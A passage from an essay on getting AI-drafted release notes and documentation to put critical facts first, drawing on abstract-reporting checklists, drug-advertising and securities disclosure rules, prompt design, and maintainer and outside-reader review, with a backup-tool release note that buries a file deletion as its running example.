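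The checklist's developers found that 250 to 300 words were enough for all of its items, so length isn't a good excuse for leaving these things out.

In *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts*, Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012) studied the effect of such a checklist on 955 trial abstracts in five leading medical journals from 2006 to 2009. They counted nine items, including side effects, that most abstracts had left out in 2006. Editors at two journals enforced the checklist by emailing authors to ask for a revision or by making changes themselves. Abstracts in those journals immediately gained an average of 1.5 items, and by the end of 2009 they reported 5.41 of the nine, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. The other three journals did not improve significantly, although one mentioned the checklist in its instructions to authors.

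The journals chose their own policies, so the two that enforced the checklist may have differed in other ways, and all five were well staffed. Studies of other fields are less clear about the cause. In *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*, the average score rose only from 38.4% to 45.4% after the checklist appeared, and journals that endorsed it did hardly better than those that didn't, though endorsing a checklist doesn't mean enforcing it. *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials* found a rise from 6.14 to 8.11 items, but none of the later abstracts named the trial's funding source.

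A complete abstract can still give the wrong impression. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that abstracts still frequently contain spin, seventeen years after the checklist came out. The checklist can make a writer mention side effects, but it can't make the writer put them in the first sentence.

US rules for drug advertising come closer to regulating emphasis. According to the text in omb.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement can fail the requirement of a "true statement" by being false or misleading about side effects or effectiveness. It can also fail by lacking a "fair balance" between the information on side effects and the information on how well the drug works, so an advertiser can break the rule without writing a false sentence.

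The FDA, the US drug regulator, also tells companies that promotional material must reveal important facts about what may happen to people who use the drug. An FDA notice explains that radio and television advertisements must present the major side effects in the soundtrack, or in both the sound and the picture, so small print on the screen isn't enough. In Lexaris' copy of the regulation, a passage on ingredients requires "equal prominence" with the names of the product's different forms.

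U.S. securities law has a similar idea, the *buried facts* doctrine, which lets courts treat a company's disclosure as inadequate if it includes an important fact but hides or scatters it so much that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't grasp what it means. The original release note would fit that description fairly well if it had mentioned the deletion in its last line.

These legal rules show that a regulator or a court can require proper emphasis as well as accuracy, but not that the rules affect what readers understand. "Balance" is also a poor guide for release notes if it means equal space, because 60 words on the deletion are enough no matter how many features the release has.

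### Instructions that might prevent the problem

A team can also try to get a better first draft. In *AI Wrote Your Docs. Nobody Read Them*, Winland blames much of the trouble on prompts that don't say who the reader is. Her example of a weak prompt is "Write documentation for this authentication module." Her stronger version describes a developer who has set up the project but never used this library, lists what that developer already knows, and asks for the most common errors and how to fix them. She also recommends asking for special cases, because generated pages tend to cover the obvious parts thoroughly and the hard ones only briefly.

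A prompt for the backup tool could read:

> Write a release note for people who already use this tool and have old backups. They are deciding whether to upgrade today and what to do first. Begin with any change that deletes, moves or locks existing files, and explain how to prevent it. If there is no such change, say so. Mark every feature that is unreleased, experimental or unsupported. Leave out changes that users won't notice.

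This is sensible, but there is little evidence that such prompts change what a model selects. Winland reports no test. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the prompts for rating importance already described "a typical reader in this field" and told the model to think about priorities. The ratings still differed from the experts', though the study didn't compare prompts with and without a description of the reader. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) has a prompt for rewriting a summary for a different audience, which lets the model change what it emphasizes. That treats emphasis as something that should vary with the reader, but it isn't evidence that the new emphasis suits the new audience.

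The most encouraging evidence is the modest improvement that Liu and colleagues got by telling models to list the main claims before writing.

General requests for quality look less promising. Asking for accuracy backfired with most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on, and asking models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. The *temperature* setting, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered more. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the study measured how broadly they worded a finding, not which findings they chose. A lower temperature wouldn't help a model that had learned to consistently put colour themes first.

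A team could also paste the must-know list into the prompt. That would probably improve coverage, and it takes no extra work once the list exists. But then the list can no longer serve as an independent check on the draft, because a fact left off the list will be missing from the draft too. This makes the test with an outside reader more important.

### Approval before publication

The Codebook maintainer found DeepWiki's pages after they were public. If somebody had asked first, the maintainer could have corrected the mistaken installation advice in one sentence. In the I'd Rather Be Writing webinar, Ferri-Benedetti says that a person always checks the output before it goes live.

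Maintainers are good at noticing when documentation describes an unreleased feature, but worse at noticing unclear text, because they already know what it means. A maintainer who wrote the retention code would read "retention defaults adjusted to 30 days" and immediately think of data being deleted. The documentation therefore still needs an outside reader, even after a maintainer approves it.

Approval also takes time that the team may not have. *Documentation theater and the acceleration paradox* (Johnson, 2025) describes how AI speeds up writing and creates a bottleneck in review. The team can reduce the load by sending the maintainer the marked must-know list instead of the whole draft. For the release note, that list has five lines, two of which need a decision. The medical journals' experience suggests that somebody has to be responsible for asking, but an email may be enough.

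Most advice that technical writers publish about reviewing AI text is about accuracy. Johnson, for example, has a model check each assertion in his release notes against the reference pages for the interface. This is a good way to catch invented features, but it would pass all ten lines of the backup tool's note.

Maintainers can't approve pages that an outside service publishes without asking, but they can label unfinished work where a generator will find it, as Codebook's README now does with its "Unreleased" heading. A label next to the code would be safer, since the generator might read the folder and miss the README.

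### When a light review is enough

A two-and-a-half-hour review is far too long for most documentation. A light review might take ten minutes, enough to name the reader, ask a maintainer for the one or two most important facts, and check whether the opening includes them. That is reasonable when readers can easily undo a mistake or will look at the code before they act, as with an internal page that helps a programmer find their way around a module.

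The full procedure makes sense when the text leads people to do something they can't reverse, or when it concerns money, security or access to their files. The number of readers also matters. Suppose 10,000 people upgrade the backup tool, 5% of them have old backups they want to keep, and half of those read only the opening. With the original note, 250 people would lose their files, and preventing that is well worth an afternoon of a reviewer's time.

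The team should use the list of code changes, rather than the draft, to decide which kind of review the draft needs. The backup tool's release note opens with a new colour theme, so a reviewer who went by the opening would think it hardly needed a review. Any change that deletes something should trigger the full procedure, however harmless the draft makes it sound.
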